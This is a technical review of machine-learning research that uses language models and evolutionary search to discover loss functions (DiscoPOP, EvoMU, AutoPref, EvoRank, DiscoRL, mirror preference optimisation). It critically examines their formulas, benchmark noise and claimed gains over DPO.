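All seven mix or reweight the familiar logistic, hinge and exponential functions. Their names make them sound more complex than they are. DBAQL stands for "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss", but its code never uses the adaptive quantile it computes. In AQL, the adaptive threshold can only move between 0.495 and 0.505. The mixing weight also changes slowly, from 63% logistic at a rho of −10 to 38% at +10, so AQL is roughly an average of the two losses it mixes.

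PADLL makes the simplest change to DPO. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and PADLL halves that weight. In the note that came with the code, GPT-4 justified this by saying that badly mismatched pairs could be outliers or errors, which is also the usual argument for the Savage loss.

Lu and colleagues had to correct some of the formulas by hand. In five of the seven, GPT-4 had used $\rho$ in places where $\beta\rho$ belonged, and the code for PFL left out $\beta$. This made no difference during the search, because $\beta$ never changed. To make the losses usable at other values of $\beta$, they replaced the incorrect $\rho$ with $\beta\rho/\tau$ and set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.05, which gives the same result as the original code when $\beta$ is 0.05.

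### A loss that starts in the wrong direction

With $z$ standing for $\beta\rho$, the DiscoPOP loss is

$$f(z) = \big(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z}, \qquad \tau = 0.05.$$

The first term is DPO's logistic loss and the second is the exponential loss. The sigmoid shifts the weight from the first to the second as rho rises, and the shift is abrupt because $\tau$ is small. The table shows the calculation for four values.

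| $\beta\rho$ | Rho when beta is 0.05 | Weight on exponential | Logistic loss | Exponential loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | −2.4 | 0.08 | 0.755 | 1.127 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| 0.08 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.654 | 0.923 | 0.878 |
| 0.24 | 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.580 | 0.787 | 0.785 |

The logistic and exponential losses both fall as $\rho$ rises, but their mixture increases between the first row and the third. This happens because weight moves onto the exponential loss, which is higher than the logistic loss everywhere. At $\rho = 0$, this shift adds 1.53 per unit of $\beta\rho$ and the decline of the two losses subtracts 0.75, so the slope is +0.78. DPO's slope at the same point is −0.5.

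At the start of training, rho is zero and the loss therefore falls as rho decreases, so the first step makes the rejected response more likely relative to the chosen one. With beta at 0.05, training keeps lowering a pair's rho until the loss reaches a local minimum at −2.37, where the odds of the rejected response over the chosen one have risen almost 11-fold. The loss pushes a pair in the right direction only if its rho gets past the local maximum at 1.44. Tang and colleagues' condition that $f'(0)<0$ excludes this function.

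The paper's formula for the loss is unreliable because the factor in front of the logistic term changes sign between two successive lines, from $\sigma-1$ to $1-\sigma$. The second line matches GPT-4's code. With the first, the loss would fall without limit as $\rho$ fell, so training would keep rewarding the model for preferring the rejected response. The paper also refers to "negative gradients" at the starting point, although the slope of the loss there is positive.

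A loss with this flaw can still train a usable model. Pairs share the model's parameters, so an update that lowers rho on one pair may raise it on another. A pair that moves beyond the hump then gets a stronger push upwards than DPO would give it. In an experiment on film reviews, 92% of the training pairs were beyond the hump, 6% were below the local minimum, and 1.35% were in between. Lu and colleagues suggest that the hump may help by creating a curriculum or adding randomness, but they did not test this by removing the hump. They report that DiscoPOP ranked preference pairs less accurately than DPO, SLiC and PADLL did, so better ranking does not explain any improvement in its answers.

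### Failures at high and low beta

The film-review experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. It was the only test that varied beta. DiscoPOP had trouble converging when beta was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher.

The shape of the loss explains the failure at low beta. Lowering beta from 0.05 to 0.01 stretches the curve fivefold along the rho axis, which moves the top of the hump from 1.44 to 7.2 and the local minimum from −2.4 to −11.9. A pair's rho now has to rise by more than 7 nats by chance before training pushes it higher. The model kept writing mostly negative reviews, with an average reward of about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the local minimum, as we would expect from the slope at the start.

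With beta at 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked, then dropped to zero, and the model's output stopped being valid numbers. The researchers attribute this to the steep gradient on the hump, which per nat of rho is 50 times as large at a beta of 2.5 as at 0.05, and propose limiting the size of each update. Numerical overflow is another possible cause. The code multiplies $e^{-\beta\rho}$ by a weight that is practically zero when rho is very negative. Once $\beta\rho$ falls below about −89, the exponential is too large for the computer's number format and becomes infinity, and infinity times zero is not a number. At a beta of 2.5, this happens when rho reaches about −36, which is possible in a training run after a spike. At 0.05, rho would have to reach about −1,770.

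Repairing the formula may have made the loss worse at ordinary values of beta. In GPT-4's original code, the mixing weight depended on rho alone, and the slope at the start was $0.077-0.75\beta$ per nat. That slope is negative for any beta above about 0.10, so training would have started in the right direction. In the repaired version the slope is $0.78\beta$, which is positive for every beta, so training starts in the wrong direction.

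### Whether DiscoPOP beats DPO

DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven on the score that guided the search, so the claim that it beats DPO depends on its results on other tasks. The table shows the main results as percentages. "LC" means length-controlled, and "official DPO" is a model that Hugging Face had released, trained with the same recipe.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4 | Same, LC | AlpacaEval 2 against SFT model, LC | Summaries against human ones | Same, LC |
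|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.2 | 12.8 | 63.3 | 88.3 | 82.8 |
| Official DPO | 12.0 | 14.7 | 59.9 | | |
| KTO | 12.6 | 13.6 | 62.8 | 85.3 | 80.3 |
| SLiC | 10.7 | 13.2 | 59.7 | 83.0 | 63.4 |
| DBAQL | 10.7 | 11.4 | 54.4 | 84.7 | 78.7 |
| AQL | 11.1 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 81.9 | 68.9 |
| PADLL | 14.1 | 14.9 | 64.1 | 88.5 | 76.1 |
| AQFL | 13.6 | 15.6 | 64.4 | 85.0 | 76.2 |
| CELL | 10.3 | 12.3 | 57.5 | 86.3 | 73.7 |
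| DiscoPOP | 13.2 | 14.8 | 65.2 | 87.6 | 81.9 |
| PFL | 8.2 | 10.7 | 56.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 |

The search score was a poor predictor of performance on the other tasks. All seven losses had beaten DPO on MT-Bench, but only three beat it in the first column. The MT-Bench winner, DBAQL, did worse than DPO in every column. Among the seven losses, the rank correlation between the MT-Bench score and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 is 0.14.

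Noise in the MT-Bench score is the likely reason. The log of the printed run can be used to estimate that noise, because two of GPT-4's proposals were almost identical to DPO. GPT-4's first proposal subtracted a margin of 0.1 from rho before multiplying by beta. With beta at 0.05, this shifts the input of the logistic function by 0.005 and changes the gradient on any pair by at most half a percent, yet the model scored 7.709, or 0.18 less than DPO. GPT-4 described a later proposal as giving recent examples more weight, but the code weighted pairs by their position in the batch. Each processor's batch held two pairs, so the relative weights were 0.9 and 1, and the model scored 7.872. Together with DPO itself and the official DPO model, which scored 7.810, these make four runs of practically the same loss, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.08.

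The best discovered loss led DPO by 0.09, just over one standard deviation. The two genuine DPO models differ by 0.078. If 100 losses were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still lead the average of all 100 by about 0.2 through luck. Training about seven models with each loss would bring a lead of 0.09 to two standard errors, but for 100 candidates that would take 2,800 GPU-hours instead of 400.

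On AlpacaEval, the headline gain from 11.23% to 13.21% is just as fragile. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so the gain of 2.0 points has a standard error of 1.4 if the errors are independent, and perhaps 1.0 if we allow for the shared prompts. The length-controlled gain is also 2.0 points, with a smaller standard error of 0.9, but it nearly disappears when DiscoPOP (14.78%) is compared with the official DPO model (14.73%). In win rate against the SFT model, DiscoPOP leads the better of the two DPO models by 1.8 points, while the two DPO models are 3.5 points apart. The published standard errors account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs.

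In summarisation, DPO beat DiscoPOP on three of the four measures, by margins of about a point. On the film-review task, with beta between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. The film-review averages cover ten rounds of text generation from each trained model, so here too they don't show how results vary between training runs.

PADLL is probably the one most worth retesting of the seven losses. It beat DiscoPOP on the search score and on six of the eight held-out measures (the table omits three of them), and it never pushes a pair in the wrong direction. It also beat DPO on seven of the eight. On the other, a length-controlled comparison of summaries with human ones, it trailed DPO by almost 7 points. PADLL's results could still be partly luck, since it was picked from seven losses.

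There are few, if any, independent retests of DiscoPOP. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include it among their eight losses. Alfano and colleagues, who searched over a different part of the objective, call DiscoPOP complementary to their work and suggest combining the two, but a proposed experiment doesn't show whether DiscoPOP beats a tuned DPO.

### The case for the search

In addition to the MT-Bench results, Lu and colleagues support their case for DiscoPOP by pointing out that three of their losses did well on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that the search had not used. They also kept the learning rate and other settings from a recipe developed for DPO, which if anything favoured the baseline. Sakana AI, where two of the researchers worked, argues in its announcement that DiscoPOP performs well across many benchmarks and that the search needs little human intervention. The company also tried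 using Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 to propose losses and found that they could generally write suitable ones.

A smaller experiment on image classification gives better evidence that the search method works. Its score, accuracy on thousands of labelled images, is far more precise than an average over 80 graded conversations. GPT-4 wrote losses for a network trained to classify images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and several beat cross-entropy, the usual choice. GPT-4 first proposed a smoothed version of cross-entropy, then a squared error, and then a combination of the two that did better than either. The best three losses also worked in other networks and in training runs 20 times as long. When Lu and colleagues withheld the scores from GPT-4, the search found fewer improvements, so the feedback helped.

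They also suggest that the hump might help by trapping pairs with unreliable labels. In the film-review data, a separate model had scored the sentiment of each response, and a small gap between a pair's two scores suggests that the pair is hard to judge. The average gap was 0.98 for the pairs stuck between the local minimum and the top of the hump, compared with 3.90 for all other pairs.

The comparison doesn't show that the hump picks out bad labels, because any loss tends to leave hard pairs poorly separated. The paper gives an average gap of 4.09 for pairs below the minimum and 1.14 for pairs beyond the hump, but 92% of pairs are beyond the hump, so these figures can't produce its overall average of 3.86. If the two figures are swapped, the average is 3.86. The pairs that the model ranked clearly wrong would then have a gap of 1.14, almost as small as the 0.98 of the trapped pairs.

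### Unlearning losses from a small model

Later searches applied the method to other kinds of loss. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used it for machine unlearning, where developers fine-tune a model to suppress certain training data, such as private or copyrighted text, without damaging the rest of its knowledge. An unlearning loss has to balance a dataset to forget against one to retain, and the best balance depends on how much the two overlap.

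Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, writes the candidate loss functions and sets the length of training. Each function takes four inputs: the average log-probability of each of the two datasets under the current model and under the reference model. The program trains LoRA adapters with each candidate and scores the result by averaging a measure of forgetting and a measure of remaining usefulness. It then prompts Qwen3-4B-Thinking for variations on the best candidates, providing their training curves and full results.

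One version of the TOFU benchmark requires Llama 2 7B Chat to forget 5% of a set of questions about invented authors. The discovered loss left the model with a utility of 0.65 on this test, versus 0.58 with SimNPO, the best hand-designed loss tested. The gain comes almost entirely from questions about the authors that the model should remember, where the correct answers had a probability score of 0.95, compared with 0.56 under SimNPO. Batorski and Swoboda also report better results than earlier losses on three further benchmarks.

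A gain of 0.07 is large compared with the differences among the other methods, five of which score between 0.56 and 0.58. The forgetting scores should be read more cautiously. One of them measures how little the model's answers overlap with those it was meant to forget, and the discovered loss reached the maximum of 1.00. A model that had never seen the data scored 0.61, because an uninformed guess shares some words with the right answer. The search rewards forgetting beyond that level, which may favour a model that refuses to answer or writes nonsense. It also selects losses using the same kinds of measure that the results table reports. Some of the advantage could come from training length rather than the formula.

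Batorski and Swoboda found that unrefined losses, sampled at random from the proposer, could compete with established ones. The best losses differed between benchmarks, but they were often simple and had no reference-model term. This suggests that unlearning had more room for improvement than preference training, where experts had spent longer on the same few formulas.

### Preferences between routes and schedules

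*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) searches for preference losses using preferences that are calculated instead of collected from people. A neural network proposes several solutions to a planning problem, such as the order in which to visit 100 cities, and the better of any two solutions, such as the shorter route, counts as preferred. The labels are therefore never wrong, and the program can score a trained network by calculating how good its solutions are, without a judge.

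The objective combines a loss for each pair with a weight that sets how much the pair counts. The program first searches for a loss with all weights equal, then keeps that loss fixed while it searches for the weights. This can miss losses and weights that only work together, but it shows which part is responsible for an improvement. Each candidate gets two short training runs, one from a fresh network and one from a partly trained network, so that the search doesn't favour losses that only help early in training.

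Candidate losses must pass behavioural checks before any training. One check swaps the preferred and less preferred solutions and requires the gradients to change sign. DiscoPOP's loss would fail this check on some pairs. For example, when $\beta\rho$ is 0.1, just beyond the hump, the loss pushes the chosen response further up. Swapping the labels changes $\beta\rho$ to −0.1, where the loss pushes the newly chosen response down, so it still favours the same response. The check takes almost no compute and requires no theory of what a good loss looks like.

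The next table shows the percentage by which the cost of each method's solutions exceeds the cost found by a conventional solver. Each cell lists the best hand-designed preference or self-training method first and the discovered objective second. The searches used only the middle size.

| Problem | Smaller | Size used in search | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 10.64 → 9.40 |
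| Vehicle routing | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.23 → 1.02 | 6.97 → 3.41 |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 0.56 → 0.53 | −1.51 → −1.72 | 0.10 → 0.07 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 4.08 → 3.05 | 8.11 → 7.63 | 7.70 → 7.64 |

The negative figures mean that the networks beat the conventional solver. The discovered objective has the lower cost in all 12 settings, eight of which were not used in the search. The tables give one cost per setting and no spread between training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise, but luck is unlikely to explain a lower cost in all 12. Some of the baselines were weak, though. On vehicle routing, POMO, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, beat all the hand-designed preference objectives at every size, but the discovered objective beat POMO too.

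The loss found for the travelling salesman problem also differs from an expert's design. BOPO, a hand-designed objective, multiplies the gap in log-probability between two routes by the ratio of their costs, which is 1.125 for routes of length 8 and 9. The discovered loss shrinks the gap when the costs are far apart. With its constant set to 0.5 for illustration, it would multiply the gap by 0.75. The weighting program then gives pairs with widely different costs more influence overall. Gu and colleagues argue that this combination lets clear-cut comparisons count for more without causing extreme updates.

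In an ablation test, the discovered loss alone reduced the average route length by 0.0039, the discovered weights alone by 0.0011, and both together by 0.0067. On flow-shop scheduling, the reductions were 0.260 for the loss, 0.201 for the weights and 0.300 for both, so most of the benefit of the weights overlapped with that of the loss.

### When the gains are smaller than the noise

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) tested directly whether a search finds real improvements or lucky scores. The task was to rank hotels for customers of the travel site Expedia with a model made of decision trees. The measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant hotels near the top of the first ten. In a first set of runs, a language model could rewrite only the training objective. The program scored candidates on a small dataset, and the researchers later rescored the winners on 60,000 hotel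 searches that the program had never used.

The scores rose steadily during the search, but the gains on new data were only 0.0004 to 0.0014. The best evolved objective beat its own starting point by 0.0002, which was well within chance. A random search with the same budget did as well or better, and a conventional ranking model with tuned settings beat both. A single change to the objective typically moved the measure by less than 0.005, which is smaller than the 95% margin of error on the small dataset (0.007 to 0.009), so the program was mostly selecting noise.

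Giving the language model expert advice made the search faster but didn't improve results on new data, and detailed diagnostic feedback made no measurable difference. Patel and Patel improved those results only by measuring more precisely. They enlarged the scoring set from 1,600 to 6,000 searches, which halved the noise and tripled the gain that carried over to new data. A stronger language model would presumably run into the same limit, since better proposals don't make the score more precise.

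They then let the same program rewrite the whole pipeline, including the input features and the choice of models. Three runs of 50 steps, at about $10 each, all beat the tuned baseline on new data. The best run led by 0.0057 (95% confidence interval 0.0041 to 0.0073), and about 70% of the gains found during the search remained on new data. Tuning still affected the ranking. On the full dataset, the retuned baseline beat one of the discovered pipelines, which regained the lead only after receiving comparable settings. The study covers one dataset and no language-model training, so its numbers don't apply to preference losses. But it suggests that searching a wider space, such as the complete reinforcement-learning rules that *RLDiscover* (2026) evolves, can produce gains when searching over the loss alone does not.

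Patel and Patel recommend building one promising candidate by hand before running a search, and checking whether its gain is more than 2.5 times the noise. For the search that produced DiscoPOP, where the noise on MT-Bench was about 0.08, a hand-built loss would have had to beat DPO by 0.2. None of the other three losses in GPT-4's first prompt beat DPO.

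## Evolutionary search within a family of losses

The search that produced DiscoPOP accepted any code that ran, including a loss that starts training in the wrong direction. In another kind of search, researchers mathematically derive a family of losses that all favour the chosen response, describe each loss by a few hundred numbers, and use an evolutionary algorithm to adjust those numbers.

### Learned update rules in reinforcement learning

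The idea comes from reinforcement learning. In 2018, OpenAI researchers evolved a neural network that acted as the loss function for simulated robots, a method they called evolved policy gradients. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes learning a whole update rule, including what an agent should predict. The researchers trained this "learned policy gradient" on simple tasks such as grid worlds, then tested it on Atari games. According to VentureBeat's *DeepMind’s AI automatically generates reinforcement learning algorithms* (2020), it beat human players on 14 of them but trailed the most advanced hand-designed algorithms.

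Discovered policy optimisation (Chris Lu and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the work on preferences because it searches inside a family with guarantees. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The objective rewards making actions with a positive advantage more probable, and subtracts a penalty called the drift, which discourages large changes. A valid drift function is never negative, and both its value and its slope are zero when the model hasn't changed. PPO's drift is one example. If an action with an advantage of 1 becomes 1.5 times as probable and PPO's limit is 1.2, the drift is 0.3, which cancels the gain beyond the limit. Lu and colleagues evolved a neural network to serve as the drift function, then studied its shape and wrote a formula that imitates it.

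The largest project of this type is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. A neural network sets the targets towards which each agent adjusts its actions and predictions. Many agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own game. The program improves the network by differentiating through the agents' updates, so DiscoRL learns its rule with gradients rather than evolution. Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, using 103 environments. They report that the rules match or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including games not used for discovery, and that adding environments improved the rules.

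*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that learning Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 cores, or about 123,000 core-hours. Gaspard also compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm, on six small tasks, and DQN scored higher on four of them. The test used small networks and 4 million steps per agent, conditions far from those in which Disco103 was learned, so it shows a limit to where the rule works well but does not contradict the *Nature* results.

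*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared how quickly Disco103 and DQN recovered when the controls of a simple ball-catching game were reversed. Disco103 led by 0.516 in average normalised score when the two had replay buffers of different capacities, but trailed by 0.090 when the capacities were equal.

### Mirror maps and the family around DPO

Alfano and colleagues applied evolutionary search to preference losses with mirror preference optimisation (MPO), presented at NeurIPS 2025. They modified the derivation of DPO by changing the penalty for deviating from the reference model.

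DPO's derivation measures the distance between two models by the KL divergence. MPO allows any Bregman divergence, which comes from a strictly convex function $h$ called the mirror map. Draw the tangent to $h$ at the reference distribution $q$. The divergence is the height of $h$ above that tangent at the new distribution $p$:

$$D_h(p,q) = h(p) - h(q) - \langle \nabla h(q),\, p-q\rangle.$$

If $h$ is the negative entropy, $\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, this is the KL divergence. If $h$ is the sum of the squared probabilities, it is the squared distance between $p$ and $q$. The choice of $h$ determines which changes are penalized most. Raising a response's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.0039 to the KL divergence, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.0001. Either change adds 0.0001 to the squared distance. The KL divergence therefore does much more than the squared distance to keep the probabilities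 of rare responses close to those of the reference model.

Let $m$ be the slope of the mirror map with respect to one response's probability. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the reward for making a response slightly more probable must balance the increase in the penalty, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, m\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)\big) - \beta\, m\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels in the difference between two rewards, as $Z(x)$ did for DPO. An increasing function $g$ then converts the difference in rewards into a training signal:

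$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[g\Big(\beta\big[m(\pi_\theta(y_w)) - m(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) - m(\pi_\theta(y_l)) + m(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

If $m=\log$, the expression in square brackets is $\rho$, and if also $g=\log\sigma$, the loss is the DPO loss. The search that found DiscoPOP changed the outer function $g$ but kept $m=\log$, whereas MPO can change both.

A second version combines preference training with SFT. It assumes that the reference model gives every response the same probability, so the reference terms cancel, and it adds a function $\psi$ of the chosen response's probability:

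$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\pi_\theta(y_w)) + \lambda\, g\big(m(\pi_\theta(y_w)) - m(\pi_\theta(y_l))\big)\big].$$

Setting $\psi=\log$, $g=\log\sigma$ and $m(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives ORPO, if $\pi_\theta$ stands for ORPO's average over tokens.

Alfano and colleagues represent each function by a small neural network with 126 hidden units so that they can search the family. The units apply increasing functions, such as cubes, roots and exponentials, with weights that can't be negative. Every candidate is therefore increasing, and its ranking term can never favour the rejected response. They add logarithmic terms to the networks' outputs so that the search can still find DPO and ORPO.

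### How the evolution works

The program needs to know how the final reward $F$ would change if it altered the networks' weights $\zeta$. Calculating this exactly would mean differentiating through an entire training run, which takes a great deal of memory. Evolution strategies estimate it by trial:

$$\nabla F(\zeta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\big(F(\zeta+\sigma\epsilon) - F(\zeta-\sigma\epsilon)\big)\Big].$$

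Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbation (not the sigmoid). The program draws 128 such lists. For each list, it adds $\sigma\epsilon$ to the current weights $\zeta$ and also subtracts it from them. This produces 256 slightly different losses, and the program trains one agent with each. If the agent from $\zeta+\sigma\epsilon$ scores 3,100 and the agent from $\zeta-\sigma\epsilon$ scores 2,900, the estimate moves towards $\epsilon$. If they score the same, that list doesn't affect the estimate. The program averages over all 128 pairs, updates the weights by a small step and repeats the process.

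The main search took 256 such steps and so trained 65,536 agents. Alfano and colleagues ran all their robot experiments on four GPUs, but the same search with 7-billion-parameter language models would take nearly 400,000 GPU-hours, at six GPU-hours per run.

The robot is a simulated four-legged "ant" that has already learned to walk. The new task penalises it for using one of its legs, much as preference training changes how an already competent language model responds. The original agent scores about 1,700 on the new task, and an agent trained directly on it scores 3,900. The preference data are 1,280 pairs of recorded walks. In the base dataset, each pair contains one walk by each agent, and a simulated judge prefers walks with a higher true reward. In the noisy datasets, a share of the labels is flipped. In the mixed-quality dataset, the agent for each walk is chosen at random, so about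 half of the pairs contain two walks by the same agent.

The table shows the average true reward of 25 agents trained with each loss. "Free" means the search could change $g$ as well as the other functions.

| Loss | Base | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
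| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,500 | 2,841 | 1,953 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| Linear (hand-designed for this study) | 3,774 | 2,841 | 3,617 | 1,569 |
| Evolved on mixed quality, free | 3,560 | 3,627 | 3,371 | 2,681 |
| Evolved on 30% flipped, free | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the loss evolved for that dataset earned 3,417, compared with 2,049 for plain SFT and 2,000 for CPO, the best of the published preference losses. Starting from the original agent's 1,700, SFT closed 16% of the distance to the target agent and the evolved loss closed 78%. The standard errors are below 100, so chance can't explain the difference. Unequal tuning doesn't explain it either, because Alfano and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of every hand-designed loss on each dataset but kept those of the evolved losses fixed when testing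 them on other datasets.

The evolved losses have less of an advantage on cleaner data. The linear loss, which raises the log-probability of the chosen walk and lowers that of the rejected one, came within 160 points of the best evolved loss on the base dataset and within 220 with 10% of the labels flipped. This simple formula therefore achieved most of the gain on these two datasets. All the evolved results come from the ant, since the paper tests only hand-designed losses on a hopping robot.

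SimPO's collapse under noise is harder to interpret. Alfano and colleagues attribute it to the lack of SFT, but they also list SimPO among the losses applied after ten epochs of SFT.

### What the search changed

The mirror map, which gives the family its name, mattered little. When Alfano and colleagues fixed $g$ at $\log\sigma$ and evolved the other functions, the two-stage search returned to DPO and the one-stage search returned to CPO with different weights. They conclude that the KL divergence was already the best choice within the family and that the larger gains came from changing $g$.

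The paper probably reports the SFT weights the wrong way round. It describes the one-stage search as giving SFT little weight on noisy data and more on mixed-quality data, and cites this as confirmation that SFT protects against noise, but those weights would suggest the opposite. With 30% of the labels flipped, the loss evolved on mixed-quality data fell to −3,967, almost the same as SimPO, which has no SFT term. This suggests that this loss is the one that gives SFT little weight.

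With $g$ free, the search found shapes that experts had avoided. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen walk minus that of the rejected one. In simplified form, the objective evolved on mixed-quality data is to maximise

$$0.82\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + 1.7\Delta + 0.33\Delta^2 + 0.36\Delta^3,$$

and the one evolved on data with 30% flipped labels is to maximise

$$0.82\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + \max(1.39\Delta^2,\ 0.12\Delta).$$

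As printed, the second formula would also reward a model for ranking a pair badly wrong, because $\Delta^2$ is positive even when $\Delta$ is negative. The family of losses rules that out, and Alfano and colleagues describe the ranking term as inactive for such pairs, so the square presumably applies only when $\Delta$ is positive. The table assumes this and shows how strongly each ranking term pushes the two walks apart, with a logistic loss (beta of 1) for comparison.

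| $\Delta$ | Logistic | Evolved on mixed quality | Evolved on 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 4.70 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.44 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 7.34 | 5.56 |

Unlike the logistic loss, the loss evolved under noise uses pairs that the model ranks wrongly only in its SFT term, and gives the most weight to those the model already ranks correctly. Once SFT has taught the agent roughly which walks are better, a pair with a flipped label looks misranked, so it has no effect outside the SFT term. PADLL, one of the losses GPT-4 wrote, is a milder version of the same idea.

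If the model's preference matches a wrong label, the loss reinforces the mistake, and does so more strongly as the gap widens. Neither evolved formula has an optimum at a finite gap. In the robot experiments, a cap on the size of each update and a limit of 12 passes through the data kept the agents from diverging.

### From the robot to language models

Alfano and colleagues then fine-tuned language models with the evolved losses. The losses that were versions of CPO performed about as well as CPO itself, while those with a free $g$ did poorly. The paper gives no scores for either group.

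The formulas suggest why. On the ant task, the log-probabilities during training lay between −14 and −8, so $\Delta$ could hardly exceed 6. The log-probabilities of two chatbot answers can easily differ by 50, and the search had never tested the function at values near that. At $\Delta=50$ the cubic formula pushes with a strength of about 2,700, compared with 7 at $\Delta=2$.

They had more success with a loss that they designed themselves from what the search had found. Temporally aware MPO (TA-MPO) gradually moves from SFT to a preference loss with a margin:

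$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha(t))\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + \alpha(t)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\gamma)\big],$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training. They tried three schedules for $\alpha$: $t$, $t^2$ and the sigmoid $\sigma(20(t-0.75))$. TA-MPO therefore counts as hand-designed.

The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval in percent, with length-controlled figures in brackets. The two datasets are dpo-mix-7k and capybara-7k.

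| Loss | Gemma 7B, dpo-mix | Gemma 7B, capybara | Mistral 7B, dpo-mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.9 (21.9) | 29.2 (25.3) | 31.0 (21.7) |
| ORPO | 27.4 (21.5) | 28.2 (24.2) | 28.0 (21.1) |
| DPO | 30.7 (31.0) | 37.9 (32.8) | 32.8 (29.5) |
| SimPO | 32.5 (25.8) | 27.3 (23.6) | 28.1 (22.6) |
| TA-MPO, $t$ | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) | 39.6 (30.4) |
| TA-MPO, $t^2$ | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) | 36.6 (27.7) |
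| TA-MPO, sigmoid | 35.4 (29.1) | 39.4 (33.8) | 41.6 (30.6) |

The sigmoid version has the highest raw win rate in all three columns. It leads DPO by 4.7, 1.5 and 8.8 points, each with a standard error of about 2.3, so only the Mistral lead is clearly beyond the noise. With length control, the differences are −1.9, +1.0 and +1.1 points. The sigmoid version then averages 31.2% and DPO 31.1%, so correcting for length removes nearly all of its average lead. TA-MPO still beats CPO, ORPO and SimPO.

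The baselines were also tuned less thoroughly than in the ant experiments. Every loss ran with beta at 0.05. Judging by Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweeps, this is too high for DPO and much too low for SimPO. With SimPO's margin at 2, the ratio of margin to beta is 80 times the recommended one. Alfano and colleagues tried five margins for SimPO but never changed its beta. They also tried three schedules for TA-MPO, which inflates its best score a little.

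The learning rate may matter more than the schedule. The sigmoid schedule gives the preference term less than 1% of the weight halfway through training and 50% at $t=0.75$, the end of the third of four epochs. The DPO and SimPO baselines had three epochs of SFT and one of preference training, so they followed nearly the same timetable. But their learning rate in the last epoch was $5\times10^{-7}$, a hundredth of TA-MPO's $5\times10^{-5}$. Training DPO with several learning rates in its last epoch would show how much of the gain comes from the formula.

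### What the cheap task bought and where it misled

With the ant task, Alfano and colleagues could do things that are nearly impossible with language models. They knew the true reward, so the search didn't depend on a judge that could be wrong. They trained 25 agents per loss and could set the share of wrong labels exactly. Their finding that common losses fail in different ways on noisy and mixed-quality data is well supported for this task, and obtaining it with language models would have taken far more compute.

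The ranking of losses on the ant datasets, however, did not carry over to language models. Among the three versions of TA-MPO, the schedule $t^2$ came first on all four ant datasets, $t$ second and the sigmoid last. On language models the order was reversed in all three columns, with or without the length correction. A researcher choosing by the ant results would have picked $t^2$, which trails DPO on every length-controlled score.

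Evidence is mixed for the general lesson that a loss should keep widening the gap between two responses after the model ranks them correctly. Raising SimPO's margin from 0 to 10 strengthens this effect, and it increased Gemma's win rate from 30.5% to 33.6% on dpo-mix but left it at about 27.5% on capybara. Adding an SFT term raised the win rate by 7.5 points on capybara but did not raise it on dpo-mix. Alfano and colleagues conclude that each insight from the robot experiments transfers, but neither of these two changes helped on both datasets.

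Gaspard shows that a proxy can fail even when it is varied by design. He trained an update rule like DiscoRL's on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks, using about 616 GPU-hours. The rule closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN on the groups of games it was trained on, and 96% on four new games from the same generator. On six games designed by people, it always beat its untrained starting point but never matched DQN. Success on new games from the generator was therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The training games always lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, so the rule may have had little practice with delayed rewards.

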